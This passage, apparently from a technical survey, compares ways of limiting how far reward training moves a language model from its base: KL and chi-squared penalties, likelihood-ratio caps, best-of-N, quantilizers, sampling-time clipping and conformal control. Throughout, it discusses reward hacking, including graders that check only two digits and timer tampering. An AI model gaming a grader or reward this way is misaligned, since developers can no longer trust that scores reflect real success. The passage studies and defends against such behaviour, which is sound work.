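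Training without a limit did much worse than the base policy in every environment. When the limit covered states and actions, χ² beat KL in all four environments where the comparison applies, but by a wide margin only in the gridworld. When it covered actions alone, KL did slightly better in three of the five environments. For glucose, nearly all the improvement came from limiting states and actions instead of actions alone, and switching from KL to χ² added little. The best pandemic result, −10.24, came from a KL limit on states alone.

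The experiments support measuring visited states more clearly than they support using χ². In the language-model experiment, χ² scored 0.13 higher than KL, but the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. The researchers also chose each penalty weight by its true reward, which a developer could not do. However, they report that χ² worked well over a wider range of weights than KL, which may matter more in practice than its best score.

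### Coverage and best-of-N

Laidlaw and colleagues study whether a policy improves on the base model, whereas Huang and colleagues ask how close it can come to a better policy, called the comparator. The regret is the comparator's true reward minus the policy's. The proxy reward has mean squared error ε² under the base model, and the proxy and true rewards both lie between 0 and R.

What matters about the comparator is its coverage, the average of its own likelihood ratio:

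C = average over the comparator's responses of (comparator's probability)/(base probability).

C is 1 + χ² for the comparator. If the comparator is the base model restricted to correct answers, and the base model is right 10% of the time, C is 10. A high C means the base model seldom gives the responses a better policy would produce.

They prove that for any algorithm, and any C from 16 up to the largest possible value, some combination of true reward, proxy and comparator makes the regret at least

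¼ · √(C · ε²).

With C = 25 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.125. A simple case shows why no algorithm can avoid a bound of this kind. Suppose the base model's responses fall into C equally likely groups and the proxy is constant. The true reward equals the proxy except in one group, where it is higher by ε√C. The mean squared error is then (1/C) · ε²C = ε², as required. The comparator always answers from that group, but the proxy gives an algorithm no information about which group it is.

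Best-of-N doesn't always reach this limit. Up to constants, its regret is at most

R · C · ln(R/ε)/N + √(N · ε²).

The first term falls with N, because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The second rises with N. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as it is under the base model, so its χ² is at most N − 1 and its average error is at most √N · ε. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which even the best N leaves regret proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. For ε = 0.001 and a small C, that is roughly 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms.

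Best-of-N matches the lower bound, up to a logarithmic factor, when the comparator's largest likelihood ratio is about as small as its average one, a condition called uniform coverage. The comparator, which is the policy worth imitating, must therefore satisfy a modest cap itself. Huang and colleagues expect that this condition usually fails. A policy that weights responses exponentially by reward can have a small average ratio but a very large maximum.

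#### InferenceTimePessimism

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus a charge of β/2 per unit of χ². Setting the derivative of this objective to zero gives the likelihood ratio

w(y) = max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The ratio rises in a straight line with the proxy reward. Under a KL penalty it rises exponentially, and under a cap it jumps from zero to M at the cutoff. In the ten-response example, a policy with χ² = 3 reaches an average proxy reward of 7.78, between the 7.48 of the cap of 4 and the 8.25 of the KL budget of ln 4. Its largest ratio is about 7, compared with 4 and nearly 16.

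A χ² penalty therefore also caps the likelihood ratio when rewards are bounded. The ratio is at most R/β + 1, which is 11 when R = 1 and β = 0.1. At the KL optimum with the same β, the ratio can reach about 22,000, but the two penalties measure different quantities, so equal values of β don't mean equal strength.

The algorithm draws N responses from the base model, uses their scores to estimate λ, and accepts or rejects draws with probabilities proportional to w. With β near ε/√C, its regret matches the lower bound up to a constant. Drawing more responses never makes its performance worse than the guarantee, because β alone controls how far the policy moves from the base model. But the best β depends on C and ε, and the developer may not know either one.

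Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K (grade-school math), MATH (harder math problems) and the math and chemistry parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, first for InferenceTimePessimism and then for best-of-8,192.

| Task | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (7B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
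| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism did better than best-of-N in eight of the twelve comparisons and did worse in the other four by less than one point each. Many of the differences are within the error margins, which are about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 to 6 points for the other tasks. The comparison also favored InferenceTimePessimism, which used the best β while best-of-N used a fixed and very large N.

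Huang and colleagues offer a good explanation for the modest gains. When answers are either right or wrong, the best policy has the same likelihood ratio on every correct answer. Average and uniform coverage are then equal, and tuned best-of-N is already near optimal. The tasks were of this kind, so they couldn't show the advantage the theory predicts for graded rewards.

### Measuring success by win rate

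The case for χ² depends on measuring reward errors by their squares. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that squared error is the wrong measure for most reward models. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which response best-of-N chooses. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between pairs of responses, so a "true" numerical reward may not exist.

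They judge a policy instead by its win rate, the probability that its response beats one from the base model, with ties counting half. They measure the proxy's quality by its pairwise error, roughly the chance that it misorders two base-model responses. By these measures, tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Its regret has two terms. The first is proportional to N times the pairwise error, and the second accounts for the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds roughly N times the base model's probability. No algorithm can do much better than the best trade-off between these terms.

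We would expect this from Hölder's inequality, because pairwise error is a mean absolute error, and the matching limit is a cap. Sriraman and Block also propose a variant whose performance doesn't decay as N grows. Its ideal policy is a quantilizer, which samples from the top 1/M of the base model's responses by proxy reward. They derive it by penalizing probability above the cap at a rate equal to the largest possible reward, and they prove that the χ² policy can do arbitrarily worse than the quantilizer on win rate.

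When ties are negligible, a quantilizer with cap M beats the base model with probability 1 − 1/(2M) as ranked by the proxy, and misordered pairs can lower this by at most M times the pairwise error. If the error is 0.5%, the best cap is 10 and the guaranteed win rate is 90%. If the error is above 12.5%, no cap guarantees a win rate above 50%. A reward model that misorders a quarter of pairs may still be useful, but this worst-case argument can't prove it.

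Sriraman and Block doubt that good comparators satisfy a uniform ratio bound when outputs are long and rewards aren't binary. A response's likelihood ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so making each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely multiplies the whole response's probability by about 21,000. Their analysis allows the comparator to break the cap and charges only for the excess. The doubt concerns what a cap costs, since a policy that meets the cap is still protected however long its responses are. (When they extend their results to win rates against other opponents, they assume a uniform ratio bound for the opponent, as a convenience.)

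Win rate seems a reasonable target for everyday chat quality, but a poor one for severe reward hacking. A response that deletes a user's files loses one comparison, and so does a slightly clumsy response. An exploit that occurs once in a million responses can change the pairwise error by at most about two in a million, however much harm it does. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error doesn't bound the loss in expected reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) defends expected reward when the scores come from a rubric, because the size of the scores is then meaningful.

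### A limit on distance has no direction

All these limits restrict how much a policy changes, but they don't steer the change toward correct responses. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* formalizes this as an impossibility result for pass-or-fail graders that accept every correct response and some incorrect ones.

For any division of the accepted responses into correct ones and hacks, we can imagine a second world in which the two groups trade places. The grader gives the same rewards in both worlds, so training produces the same record and makes the same updates. An update that makes hacks rarer in one world therefore makes correct responses rarer in the other. This means no method that relies only on the grader's feedback can guarantee that it will reduce hacks without reducing correct responses in every such world. The paper applies this argument to KL penalties, and it also covers caps and χ²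 limits, since developers compute them without knowing which responses are correct.

This is consistent with the guarantees above, because they depend on an assumption about error under the base model, which can rule out one of the two worlds. If hacks make up 1% of the base model's responses and correct answers make up 30%, a developer who knows that hacks are rare can rule out the world where the two groups are reversed. But someone has to check responses to find out that hacks are rare.

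In the paper's language-model experiment, the model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, and the grader checked only the last two digits. The researchers first trained a small Qwen model on demonstrations of which 30% were correct and 30% were hacks. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. If the model began with a hack rate near 30%, even a likelihood-ratio cap of 3.4 would have allowed it to hack every time.

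They then used audits, which check whether an accepted response is correct, to push training away from known hacks while preserving the immediate growth in acceptance. Accuracy rose to 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The task was simple and the audits were accurate, so the size of the effect may not carry over to harder settings. Still, the result suggests that developers should use audits to correct training as well as to choose the limit.

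### When a cap is too cautious and when χ² trusts too much

A cap is too cautious when the developer has good reason to believe no rare response has a huge error. In the ten-response example, a mean absolute error of 0.1 leads to a best cap of 10 and a guaranteed true reward of 7.7. If the developer knows instead that the root-mean-square error is 0.1, the best policy always gives the top response, with a likelihood ratio of 50, and guarantees a true reward of 10 − 0.1 × √50, or about 9.3. The cap would lower the guaranteed reward by 1.6 points to protect against errors the developer has ruled out.

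But squared error is harder to estimate, because rare and severe errors dominate it. Suppose a proxy has an ordinary root-mean-square error of 0.1, plus one exploit that occurs once in a million responses and whose true reward is 1,000 lower than its proxy reward. The exploit adds only 0.001 to the mean absolute error, but it raises the mean squared error from 0.01 to about 1. A developer who checks 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of missing the exploit, and would then underestimate the squared error by a factor of about 100.

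A cap of 10 limits the expected harm from this exploit to 0.01. The corresponding χ² limit of 9 allows the exploit in 0.3% of responses, for an expected harm of 3, and a KL budget of ln 10 allows an expected harm of about 200.

If no error exceeds L, the mean squared error is at most L · k, so the developer doesn't need to estimate it separately. On a math problem where a wrong answer produces an error of at most 1 and k is 0.01, a χ² limit of 24 keeps the average error below 0.5, and a cap of 25 on the likelihood ratio keeps it below 0.25. A developer might well accept the weaker χ² bound because it leaves the model more freedom to learn. For an agent with access to real systems, nobody knows L, so a cap seems the better choice.

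## How a cap can be enforced

A developer can apply a cap during training or when sampling a response. It is easier to enforce during sampling, because the cap can then hold exactly, no matter how wrong the proxy reward is.

### Choosing among the base model's own responses

The most direct way to imitate a quantilizer is to draw N responses from the base model, score them with the proxy reward, and return one at random from the top k. With N = 100 and k = 10, this is roughly the same as sampling from the top tenth of the base model's output.

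The result only approximates a quantilizer, but the cap of N/k is exact for any N. Each draw has probability π0(y) of being the response y, and the system returns any given draw with probability at most 1/k. Adding up over the N draws gives

π(y) ≤ (N/k) · π0(y).

In the ten-response example, choosing from the top 10 of 100 gives an average proxy reward of 8.58, compared with 8.70 for the exact quantilizer with M = 10.

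Best-of-N is the case k = 1, so its likelihood ratio is at most N. The same bound holds for any rule that returns one of N base-model draws, even if an attacker controls the reward model. One such rule is the soft best-of-N that Aminian and colleagues study, which picks one of the N draws at random with weights that grow exponentially with the score.

Enforcing a cap by sampling from the base model requires a limit on the number of draws. If a system keeps drawing until a response passes a test, every accepted response has a likelihood ratio of one over the acceptance rate, and *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the system's KL divergence from the base model is −ln of that rate. If the base model passes only by using an exploit, once in a million responses, the system will draw about a million responses and then return the exploit every time. An algorithm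 in *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) avoids this problem. It accepts or rejects up to N draws from the base model and, if it rejects them all, returns one more without testing it, which keeps the ratio to at most N + 1.

### Best-of-N compared with a quantilizer

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities when no two responses have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a base-model response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N returns y when all N draws score no higher than y and at least one of them is y, so

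π(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

Since F(y) − F⁻(y) = π0(y), factoring the right-hand side shows that it is at most N · π0(y), the same bound as before. For a rare response that outscores a fraction u of the base model's output, the ratio is about N · u^(N−1). This ratio is close to N for the highest-scoring responses and falls smoothly as the score decreases, whereas a quantilizer's ratio stays at M down to the cutoff and then drops to zero. When N is large, about 37% of best-of-N's responses come from below the top 1/N of the base model's output.

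| Response | Proxy reward | Base | Quantilizer, M = 10 | Best-of-10 | Best-of-10 ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.183 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.218 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.241 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.079 | 0.8 |
| 6 to 10 | 5 or less | 0.70 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.04 |

Best-of-10 has an average proxy reward of 8.10, which is 0.6 less than the quantilizer's. Matching the quantilizer would take best-of-18, which has a largest ratio of about 15. Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-N beats the base model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, as ranked by the proxy. That limit is 91% for N = 10, while a quantilizer with M = 10 beats the base model 95% of the time. However, best-of-N is simpler to run, and it keeps more variety because it sometimes chooses responses from below the quantilizer's cutoff.

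Best-of-N also has a well-known KL bound. Suppose the scores are continuous, and let u be the fraction of the base model's output that the winner outscores. The winner's ratio is N · u^(N−1), and ln u averages −1/N for the best of N draws. The KL divergence is therefore

ln N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound when there are finitely many responses. If the base model has two equally likely responses, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as N increases. For long texts the formula is nearly exact, because the base model is very unlikely to produce the same text twice in N draws. In the ten-response example, the true value is 1.38 nats and the formula gives 1.40.

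Researchers often compare best-of-N with reinforcement learning by plotting reward against KL divergence, but these plots hide a difference in safety. Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of at most 5.9 nats from the base model. If the base model uses an exploit once in a million responses, a trained model with the same divergence could use it in about 48% of responses, but best-of-1,000 can use it in at most 0.1%.

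### Clipping a trained model

A developer who already has a trained model π can clip it when sampling. The method needs a threshold τ and the probability of each sampled response under both π and the base model.

1. Draw a response y from the trained model.
2. Accept it with probability min(1, τ · π0(y)/π(y)).
3. If it is rejected, start again.

A response with a ratio below τ always passes. One with a ratio of 10τ passes a tenth of the time. The chance of drawing y and accepting it is min(π(y), τ · π0(y)). Let ψ be the sum of these chances over all responses, which is also the overall acceptance rate. The accepted responses then have the distribution

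min(π(y), τ · π0(y)) / ψ,

and the system needs 1/ψ draws on average.

Dividing by the acceptance rate ψ raises every ratio, so the true cap is τ/ψ, not τ. For Model 1 in the sorting example, with τ = 2, clipping cuts the probability of tampering from 0.09 to 0.02 and does not change the probabilities of the other responses. The acceptance rate is 0.93, so the true cap is 2.15 and the final probability of tampering is 0.0215. The average true reward rises from 0.43 to 0.91, and sampling takes about 1.08 draws per response.

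The gap between τ and the true cap is much larger for a badly hacked model. Suppose training has raised a one-in-a-million exploit to 99.99% of responses. With τ = 1,000, the chance of drawing and accepting the exploit is 0.1%, and the chance of drawing anything else is 0.01%. The acceptance rate is therefore 0.11%, and 91% of accepted responses use the exploit, so the true cap is about 900,000. A very low acceptance rate is a warning sign that the true cap is far above τ.

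There are two ways to fix this. The developer can lower τ until τ/ψ equals the intended cap, which is always possible for a cap above 1. In this example a true cap of 1,000 requires a τ of about 0.1. Or the system can stop redrawing. If it rejects the first response and returns a fresh draw from the base model instead, the policy becomes

min(π(y), τ · π0(y)) + (1 − ψ) · π0(y),

whose ratio can't exceed τ + 1. The exploit then appears in about 0.1% of responses when τ = 1,000, and the developer doesn't have to estimate ψ. With up to m tries before the fallback, the ratio is at most mτ + 1.

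Neither fix turns the hacked model into a good one. Nearly all of its responses would now come from the base model or resemble the base model's responses, so the developer would gain almost nothing from training. Clipping works best on a model that has learned mostly useful behavior and some exploits.

The guarantee also depends on the probabilities matching the distribution that the system samples from, including any temperature setting or rule that discards unlikely tokens. Small errors on each token add up in the log-ratio of a long response.

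### Compute cost as the cap grows

Any method that returns one of its draws from the base model must make, on average, at least as many draws as the largest likelihood ratio of its output distribution to the base model. This is because the probability of returning y can't exceed the average number of times the method draws y, which equals the average number of draws times y's probability under the base model.

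| Method | Largest ratio | Draws for a cap of 10 | Draws for a cap of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice from the top 10 of N | N/10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Best-of-N | N | 10 | 1,000 |
| Clip and redraw | τ/ψ | 1/ψ | 1/ψ |
| Clip, with one try and a base-model fallback | τ + 1 | at most 2 | at most 2 |

Clipping takes less compute as the cap loosens, because the system rejects fewer responses. The developer already did the search during training. Each draw requires running the base model over the response to get its probability, which is usually much faster than generating the response.

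Clipping can also sample from the base model, accepting each draw with probability min(1, π(y)/(τ · π0(y))). The output distribution is the same, but the average number of draws is τ/ψ, which equals the true cap. This is fewer draws than sampling from the trained model takes when τ is below 1, and more when τ is above 1. For the hacked model with a true cap of 1,000, clipping takes about 1,000 draws from the base model or 10,000 from the trained one.

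So any of these methods is practical for a cap of 10, but a cap in the thousands is practical for everyday use only with a trained model.

### Setting the threshold from data

Clipping enforces a threshold but doesn't say what it should be. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, choose it from measured losses. The user states a risk tolerance α, such as "at most 20% of proposals may be infeasible", and the method looks for the loosest clip that meets it. (They call the threshold β, which here stands for the charge in a KL penalty.)

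The method starts with a safe policy π0 whose average loss is at most α. It also needs calibration data, which are actions from the safe policy or from earlier rounds, each with a measured loss. Weighting these losses gives an estimate of an undeployed policy's risk. For example, if the clipped policy would take an action three times as often as the policy that produced the data, that action's loss gets a weight of 3.

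The search goes through possible thresholds from smallest to largest. For each one, it

1. computes the clipped policy and the weight wᵢ of each calibration action;
2. adds one imaginary future action, with the largest weight it could have, w_max, and the worst possible loss, B;
3. computes the weighted average loss, (Σ wᵢ · lossᵢ + w_max · B)/(Σ wᵢ + w_max);
4. stops if this exceeds α, and keeps the last threshold that passed.

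The method accepts a threshold only if all the tighter thresholds also pass. If it instead tested every threshold and picked the loosest that looked safe, it would favor thresholds whose risk the data happened to underestimate.

The imaginary action makes the method cautious when data are scarce. Suppose losses are either 0 or 1, and all n calibration actions came from the base model and had zero loss. Their weights add up to about n, and the largest possible weight is the true cap M, so the estimated risk is about M/(n + M). With 1,000 calibration actions with zero loss and a risk tolerance of 1%, the method would allow a cap of about 10.

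#### The guarantee

Prinster and colleagues prove that the deployed policy's expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen threshold would change, in relative terms, if one calibration observation were replaced. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.24.

The theorem assumes that the safe policy meets the tolerance, that losses lie between 0 and B, and that all the policies give positive probability to the same actions. It makes no assumption about how the optimized policy was trained. The guarantee holds on average over prompts and calibration sets, not for each prompt, and it can fail if the mix of prompts changes. It also applies to exact weights, which take too much computation after several rounds. The implementation treats past data as if they came from a mixture of the earlier policies, and it estimates w_max by the largest weight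 in a sample. The theorem doesn't strictly cover these approximations.

#### Active learning and sequence design

The active-learning experiments added records to a model's training data from three datasets, on robot-arm motion, airfoil noise and medical spending. The selection favored records for which the model's predictions were uncertain. The researchers made unusual records more likely to be infeasible, so favoring uncertain records made violations more likely. With α = 0.2, the method kept the violation rate at the target while prediction error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without control.

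The sequence-design experiment is closer to training a language model on a reward. The task was to find 32-token sequences that score highly on a synthetic function that imitates protein design, in which certain neighboring pairs of tokens make a sequence infeasible. The safe policy was a 14-million-parameter transformer fine-tuned on improvements found by a genetic algorithm. The researchers then improved it over 20 rounds with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs.

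Without control, more than 80% of the sampled sequences soon became infeasible. With control, the infeasible share followed the chosen tolerance and the scores still improved. Tolerances above 0.6, which are very loose by safety standards, gave slightly better scores than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences. The result shows that clipping can improve scores in a search problem, but it doesn't show that strict limits can be imposed without lowering them.

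#### What hidden errors take away

In both experiments, a program could label each calibration action as feasible or infeasible. In reward hacking, the corresponding loss is the hidden cost, which has no such label. A developer could have people audit the calibration responses and use their verdicts as the loss, but the guarantee would then cover only the harms the auditors recognize. If they miss an exploit, its loss is counted as zero, and the resulting threshold may be too loose.

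Rare, severe harms are a problem even when auditors are perfect. If the worst possible loss is 1,000 and the tolerance is 0.01, the imaginary action alone exceeds the tolerance until there are about 100,000 calibration responses. Until then, the method falls back on the safe policy, which is right given so little evidence but prevents any learning.

The method still helps somewhat against hidden errors, because its cap of τ/ψ also limits harms that nobody measured. But the developer can't claim to have chosen that cap with those harms in mind.

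### Why PPO's clipping is not a cap

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, also clips a likelihood ratio. For each token it computes the ratio ρ of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the response. It then maximizes the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where the advantage A is positive if the outcome was better than expected, and the clip function replaces any ρ outside the interval with the nearest endpoint.

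Because this ratio compares the new policy with the previous one, the permitted change compounds. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token that leads to an exploit starts with a probability of 1%. If each update raises that probability by the full 20%, it reaches about 38% after 20 updates, while the ratio stays within the interval at every update.

The clip also does not keep the ratio inside the interval during a single update. When A is positive and ρ passes 1 + ε, the objective becomes flat and that token stops contributing to the gradient. This removes the incentive to go further, but nothing pulls the ratio back. One large step can move the ratio past the limit, and so can updates for other tokens, because all tokens share the same network. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) reported that PPO does not strictly restrict the ratio or keep the policy within a fixed distance of the old one.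 *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) adds that even the best solution to the clipped objective may lie outside that limit, since the clipped term is constant beyond it. According to *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the clip checks only a noisy estimate of how far the policy has moved, based on the one token the model sampled.

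*ODIN* (2024), a study of models that learn to write longer answers to get higher scores from a reward model, points out that the ratio is always 1 if training uses each batch for one update and then samples a new one. The clip then has no effect, so the model can move any distance from its base.

That study also found that clipping can reduce reward hacking. With a smaller ε, the best models scored about 2.5 points higher at a given response length, although the pattern was less clear when training also clipped the rewards. Slower updates can therefore help, but they don't limit how far the model ends up from the base model.

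### Can training impose a cap directly?

One way to train toward a cap M is to penalize probability above it, as Sriraman and Block do to derive their quantilizer. In practice, the developer would subtract a penalty λ, as large as the full range of rewards, from the reward of any sampled response whose likelihood ratio to the base model exceeds M.

Training only approximates that quantilizer, however, and the penalty measures total excess probability, not the largest ratio. Suppose M = 10, λ = 1, and the trained model uses an exploit in 0.1% of responses that the base model uses in one in a million. The exploit's ratio is 1,000, a hundred times the cap, but the violation adds only about 0.001 to the average penalty. A training run could easily end with violations of that size.

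Benjamin Kolb's project proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* treats a quantilizer as the base model conditioned on reaching a threshold score. Developers can use standard methods to train a model toward this distribution if they first replace the hard condition with a smooth one. The smooth condition acts as a reward that rises up to the threshold and then levels off, so the model gains almost nothing more by scoring far above the threshold.

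The largest ratio then depends on how often the base model reaches the threshold, which varies by prompt, so the same threshold can give different caps on different prompts. Kolb also describes a difficulty with random environments. Because an agent can't control chance, training it to act as if a high score were certain can make it take bad gambles. The document is a plan and reports no experiments.

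Ordinary training with a bounded reward and a KL penalty gives the implicit cap derived earlier, but that cap holds only at the exact optimum. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off.

A developer can also train a model to imitate a capped policy. Beirami and colleagues mention that the makers of Llama 2 fine-tuned it on best-of-N responses. The examples satisfy the cap, but the model trained on them may exceed it on rare responses because it generalizes from the examples. These training methods can all bring a model close to a cap, but the developer still has to clip at sampling time to guarantee it.

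### Checking a cap from samples

Research on copyright also limits the largest log-ratio, which *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) calls the "max KL divergence". *CPR* (2024), which works with image generators, plots a histogram of the log-ratios of sampled outputs and reads the maximum from its right-hand end.

Developers can do the same for a language model. They should draw the responses from the trained model, because a response above the cap is more than M times as common there as under the base model. A single ratio above M proves that the model breaks the cap, but a sample with no such ratio doesn't prove that the model stays within it, because the largest ratio observed is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

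If none of n sampled responses has a likelihood ratio above the cap M, the developer can be 95% confident that such responses make up less than about 3/n of the model's output, or 0.03% for 10,000 samples. But an exploit that the base model uses once in a trillion responses could still appear once in 10,000 responses from the trained model, a likelihood ratio of 100 million.

This weaker result does support a weaker guarantee. If at most a fraction δ of the trained model's responses exceed the cap, hidden costs are never negative and no hidden cost exceeds L, then the expected hidden cost is at most

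M · k + δ · L.

With M = 10, k = 0.01 and δ = 0.0003, the bound is 0.1003 when L = 1, and responses that the sample may have missed account for only 0.0003 of it. When L = 1,000, the bound is 0.4, and those responses account for 0.3.

Vyas and colleagues prove that a cap on individual outputs also applies to any set of outputs, so an outside auditor without access to the probabilities can test it by counting. Under a cap of 10, a model can tamper with a timer at most ten times as often as its base does, however many ways there are to write the code. If an auditor sees tampering in 50 of 1,000 responses from the trained model and in none of 10,000 from the base, that is strong evidence that the model breaks the cap.

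## What each limit costs in capability

Some responses are rare in the base model because they are good, and a limit on how far training can move the model from the base restricts these along with the exploits. The loss in capability depends on how rare the good responses are. If the base model's scores vary smoothly, a cap reduces capability little more than a KL budget does, but it can prevent most of the possible gain if success depends on a skill that the base model almost never shows.

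### Smoothly varying rewards

Suppose the proxy reward has a standard normal distribution under the base model. A quantilizer with M = 1,000 samples from the top 0.1% of responses, whose rewards start at 3.09 and average 3.37. Each of these responses has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, so the quantilizer's KL divergence from the base model is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The best policy with the same KL divergence has an average reward of √(2 × 6.9), or about 3.72. The cap therefore gives up about a tenth of the proxy reward gain that a KL limit of 6.9 nats would allow.

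| M | Mean reward, cap of M | Mean reward, KL budget of ln M | Cost of the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.75 | 2.15 | 18% |
| 100 | 2.67 | 3.03 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 3.37 | 3.72 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.95 | 5.26 | 6% |

The KL optimum gets its extra reward from the far tail. Half of its responses have a likelihood ratio above 1,000, and about 3% have a ratio above a million. A developer using a cap would need an M of about 3,750 to reach the same mean reward of 3.72. That cap would still keep an exploit that the base model produces one time in a million below 0.4% of responses.

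### Measured curves of reward against KL

Researchers have plotted reward against KL divergence since at least 2022, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized language models against learned reward models and scored the results with a separate "gold" reward. The learned, or proxy, reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. The gain grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

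Later work replaced this empirical rule with an exact limit. For the optimum π\* of a KL penalty, r(y) equals β · ln(π\*(y)/π0(y)) plus a constant. Averaging this over the optimum's responses, and subtracting its average over the base model's, gives

gain in reward = β · (KL(π\*‖π0) + KL(π0‖π\*)).

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves this and shows that the square-root rule is exact when rewards are normal, because the two divergences are then equal. The paper also writes the gain as the covariance, under the base model, between the reward and the optimum's likelihood ratio, so a developer can estimate the curve from scored base-model responses before training. The developer can also estimate the curve for a cap from the same responses, by averaging the top 1/M of the scores.

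The paper compared four methods against this limit on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and giving safe answers with a 7-billion-parameter one. Best-of-N was on or near the limit at every KL divergence tested. PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimization were well below it, even after a broad search over settings.

This is encouraging for caps, because best-of-N satisfies a cap of N. It also fits the calculation for normally distributed rewards, in which, at 5.9 nats, best-of-1,000 averages 3.24 and the KL optimum averages 3.44. On these two tasks, imperfect training reduced reward more than a cap would have.

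However, the experiment couldn't have detected much of the reward lost to a cap at the high end. It estimated the limit from 10,000 base-model responses per prompt, so the estimate couldn't exceed the best score among them, and best-of-10,000 was almost certain to come close to that estimate. The comparison couldn't measure any further reward that a KL budget could extract from rarer responses.

These curves also measure the reward the methods were optimizing, so a policy can lie on the limit and still be hacking. Wahi gives an exact example with five outputs. The best one has a true reward of 0.9 and makes up 16% of the base model's output. The proxy gives higher scores to two rarer outputs, whose true rewards are only 0.4 and 0.1. As the KL penalty weakens, average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls. With best-of-N, it peaks at about 0.68.

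A quantilizer with M = 5 does better on the same numbers, reaching a true reward of 0.79. Its sharp cutoff falls just below the good output, which makes up 80% of its responses. At M = 25 the quantilizer produces only the two overrated outputs, and its true reward drops to 0.36. So a cap that lowers proxy reward can still raise true reward, but only if M happens to suit the proxy's flaw. A second proxy in Wahi's example overrates the most common output. With that proxy, true reward falls from the start under both a KL penalty and best-of-N.

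### A rare skill

Suppose success is all or nothing and the base model solves a task once in 10,000 tries. A cap of 1,000 allows a success rate of at most 10%. A budget of 6.9 nats allows about 80%, which is 8,000 times the base rate.

By the same calculation, an exploit with a one-in-a-million probability could reach 55% under the same budget. Both limits depend only on probabilities, so neither distinguishes skills from exploits. A KL budget sacrifices little capability because it lets rare behavior become common, and that includes rare exploits.

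A developer who wants the skill can instead loosen the cap. With M = 8,000, the model can solve the task 80% of the time, while the exploit, which has a base probability of one in a million, stays at or below 0.8%. This works because the skill is 100 times as common as the exploit in the base model. If the skill were as rare as the exploit, an 80% success rate would require a cap of 800,000, which would let the exploit reach 80% too.

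Whether a cap is affordable therefore depends on how rare the useful behavior is before reward training.

### What repeated sampling finds in the base model

The usual evidence is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and math problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

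In a controlled experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Five other algorithms gave similar results, with pass@1 between 23.8% and 28.1% and pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7%.

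Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They checked 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time and found that it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them.

#### From pass@k to a cap

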